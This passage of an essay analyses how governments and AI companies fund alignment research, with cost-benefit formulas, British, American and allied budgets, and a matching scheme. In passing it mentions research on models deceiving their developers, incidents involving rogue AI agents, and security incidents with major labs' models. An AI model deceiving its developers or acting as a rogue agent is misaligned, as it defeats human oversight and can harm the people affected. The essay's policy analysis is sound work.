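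Developers' own safety budgets would be a better comparison, but companies rarely publish them and define safety in different ways. Safety spending may include both a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers and research on whether a model is deceiving its developer. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. It disbanded the team working on this in May 2024, and Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received that much computing power.

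Anthropic has recently been moving staff to safety work, with 100 or more people still to move. If each costs about $1 million a year, including computing power, together they would cost roughly $100 million a year or more, which is close to the public total above. Private spending on safety is therefore probably larger than public spending, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of it goes to alignment or how much of the work the companies will publish.

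### How much national interest would justify

The amount worth spending depends on how much risk the research could remove and how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that research could remove at most a fraction *R* of the probability of a global catastrophe over the next decade, measured in absolute terms, and that total spending of *F* removes

*R* × (1 − e^(−*F*/*K*)).

Here *K* is the amount that achieves about 63% of what is possible. If *V* is what a country would pay to remove a certain catastrophe from its own future, valued at the same rate as small risks, its best total is

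*F* = *K* × ln(*V* × *R*/*K*),

or nothing if *V* × *R* is smaller than *K*. At that point the next dollar brings its citizens exactly a dollar's worth of safety.

The next table uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, including $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate. It also assumes that research could remove 1 in 10,000 of risk and that *K* is $5 billion, two figures invented to show how the calculation works.

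| Whose deaths count | Value of removing all the removable risk | Best spending over a decade | Share of the removable risk that goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $1,780 billion | $29 billion | 99.7% |
| Americans' | $65 billion | $13 billion | 92% |
| Japanese people's | $24 billion | $8 billion | 79% |
| British people's | $14 billion | $5 billion | 63% |
| Singaporeans' | $1.2 billion | Nothing | None |

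If the United States considered only its own interests, it would spend less than half as much on alignment research as would be best for the world, but that spending would still remove over nine-tenths of the risk that research can remove. Most of the reduction comes from the early spending, and one country benefits enough to fund that much by itself. This isn't true of most precautions that slow a country's own AI industry, so the gap between national and global interest matters less for research than for regulation.

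If research could remove only 1 in 100,000 of risk, the American figure falls to about $1.3 billion over the decade, or $130 million a year, and the other countries in the table would spend nothing if acting alone. Below about 1 in 130,000, the United States would spend nothing either. *F* includes private money, so the government's share is whatever companies and charities don't fund.

At present rates, public spending worldwide would total about $1.2 billion over ten years. That is far too little on the table's assumptions, even for the United States alone, but about right on more pessimistic ones. The claim that governments underfund alignment research therefore depends on the research being able to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 100,000. People who put that probability at several per cent will find this easy to believe, unless they think the research is nearly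 hopeless.

### Do governments cut back when others pay?

Britain has the largest known government budget for alignment research, although it has about a fifth as many citizens to protect as the United States. In the formula, a dollar spent by anyone else lowers a selfish government's own best contribution by a dollar. If free-riding were the main cause of low budgets, small countries would therefore leave the work to the United States, which has the most to gain.

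Other governments have mostly responded to British spending by contributing. Canada's safety institute backed the Alignment Project at its launch, and Australia's joined later. The launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, so American interest did not discourage Britain.

Outside money may have let the UK government do less to fund alignment research. In February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and others added money, the government promised a second round of grants that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, AISI said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). But a change of priorities or a wait for the autumn Budget would explain the delay equally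 well.

The October increase followed events in Britain and abroad that alarmed the public. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to the year's security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Budget also gave £40 million to a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

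With so few countries and only about three years of budgets, no statistical test is possible, but the limited evidence fits domestic politics better than free-riding. British ministers also defend alignment research as a way to build the public trust needed for people to adopt AI. A government with that motive would fund research on the failures that deter customers, which are not necessarily the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

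### Would developers pay anyway?

A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so developers have good commercial reasons to fund some alignment research. They have much weaker reasons to study rare disasters. In the earlier example, a catastrophe cost the world $100 trillion but cost the company's owners only $200 billion, or 0.2% of the total. A company may also be reluctant to publish a finding that helps competitors or suggests it should delay a product.

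OpenAI's support for outside work is some evidence that private research leaves gaps. When the company gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. But company money can compromise independence. AISI tests OpenAI's models, and Transformer notes that one of the project's advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board.

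### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Governments may keep safety methods from their rivals because some of these methods also make AI more capable, an overlap that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for seeing how a model works, for example, could help an overseer catch dangerous behaviour and also help a developer build a stronger model.

They list work that researchers can separate fairly cleanly from capabilities, including incident procedures, tests for safety properties and shutdown mechanisms. Their other list, of work that is harder to separate, includes technical alignment research and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. This weakens the best-shot argument where it matters most, because the breakthroughs that one country could supply to everyone are also the ones it has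 most reason to keep to itself.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it later helped turn language models into successful products. The overlap did not stop the researchers from publishing the method, which is why it spread across the industry. But they did this work before governments treated AI as a strategic technology.

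Some of the Alignment Project's grants show the overlap. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that could make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and they will also check whether the method trains models faster and improves their performance. A grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, raises the problem less. It funds a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

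Overlap has a second effect, which partly offsets the first. If a method also makes models more capable, companies will pay for it themselves, so public money does more good where a result would improve safety but earn nothing. Funders have to judge this case by case, and applicants have reason to present capability research as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". They suggest that trusted intermediaries could hold sensitive details while developers adopt the principles, but a foreign government might doubt that it was getting the whole method.

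### Is money what the field lacks?

More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project for grants. Its staff shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million more. Expert reviewers may have rejected some of those on merit, so £18 million is the most extra funding the shortlist could have used. The number of applicants is evidence of interest more than of quality.

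The number of researchers may also limit how quickly funding can grow. At the same average grant size, $1 billion a year would pay for about 1,700 projects, twice the number of applications. A fund of that size would first have to train researchers or draw them from other fields, or else spend most of its money on computing power. The Alignment Project already funds researchers from other fields, including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Amazon supplies some of the project's computing power.

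Government hiring can move safety researchers between employers without increasing their number. Britain's AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the recruits from those companies already worked on safety, Britain has gained expertise that the companies lost, though the recruits may now publish more and can examine several developers' models.

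Public money can displace private money in the same way. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending draws in about £2 of private spending, but this is an average across all fields, and DSIT has an interest in a high figure because it has to defend its budget. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies may invest less in safety if they are expected to give away the results. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million as companies and other funders joined. This is the opposite of displacement, unless the companies paid for outside grants with money they would otherwise have spent on their own research.

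### Paying together

The Alignment Project is the main working example of joint funding. Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia contribute, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities. The first grants, of between £50,000 and £1 million, went to researchers in eight countries. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab also combines public and private support, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. However, it works on detecting biological threats rather than on alignment.

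Government safety institutes also cooperate through an international network formed in 2024, but each sets its own budget. Some researchers have proposed a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, whose members pay according to national income. Such a laboratory could afford more computing power than any university. It would also concentrate the talent that matters under the best-shot argument, but fewer independent teams would be trying different approaches.

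A matching scheme can help fund a programme that is too expensive for any one country. Suppose a programme would cost $1 billion and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by one in a million. Using the same inputs as before, it would be worth about $650 million to the United States, so a selfish American government would refuse to pay for it. The European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada together would gain about $1.35 billion.

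| Who pays | American payment | American net gain | Payment by the other four | Net gain of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | None | None |
| United States alone | $1 billion | −$350 million | None | $1.35 billion |
| Dollar-for-dollar match | $500 million | $150 million | $500 million | $850 million |

With the match, each American dollar buys two dollars of research, and the programme becomes worth funding for both sides. The United States needs to make its $500 million conditional on the match, because otherwise the others could wait to see whether it would pay the rest. China and every other country outside the scheme would benefit without paying, but the payers still gain more than they spend, so the arrangement survives free-riding that would break up a climate treaty.

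Matching works only if the money is new. A government could relabel an existing university programme as its contribution, and a company could count research it had already planned. The organisers would need to agree in advance what counts as alignment research and compare each contributor's spending with earlier years. This comparison would be easier for governments, which publish their budgets, than for developers, whose safety spending outsiders can't check.
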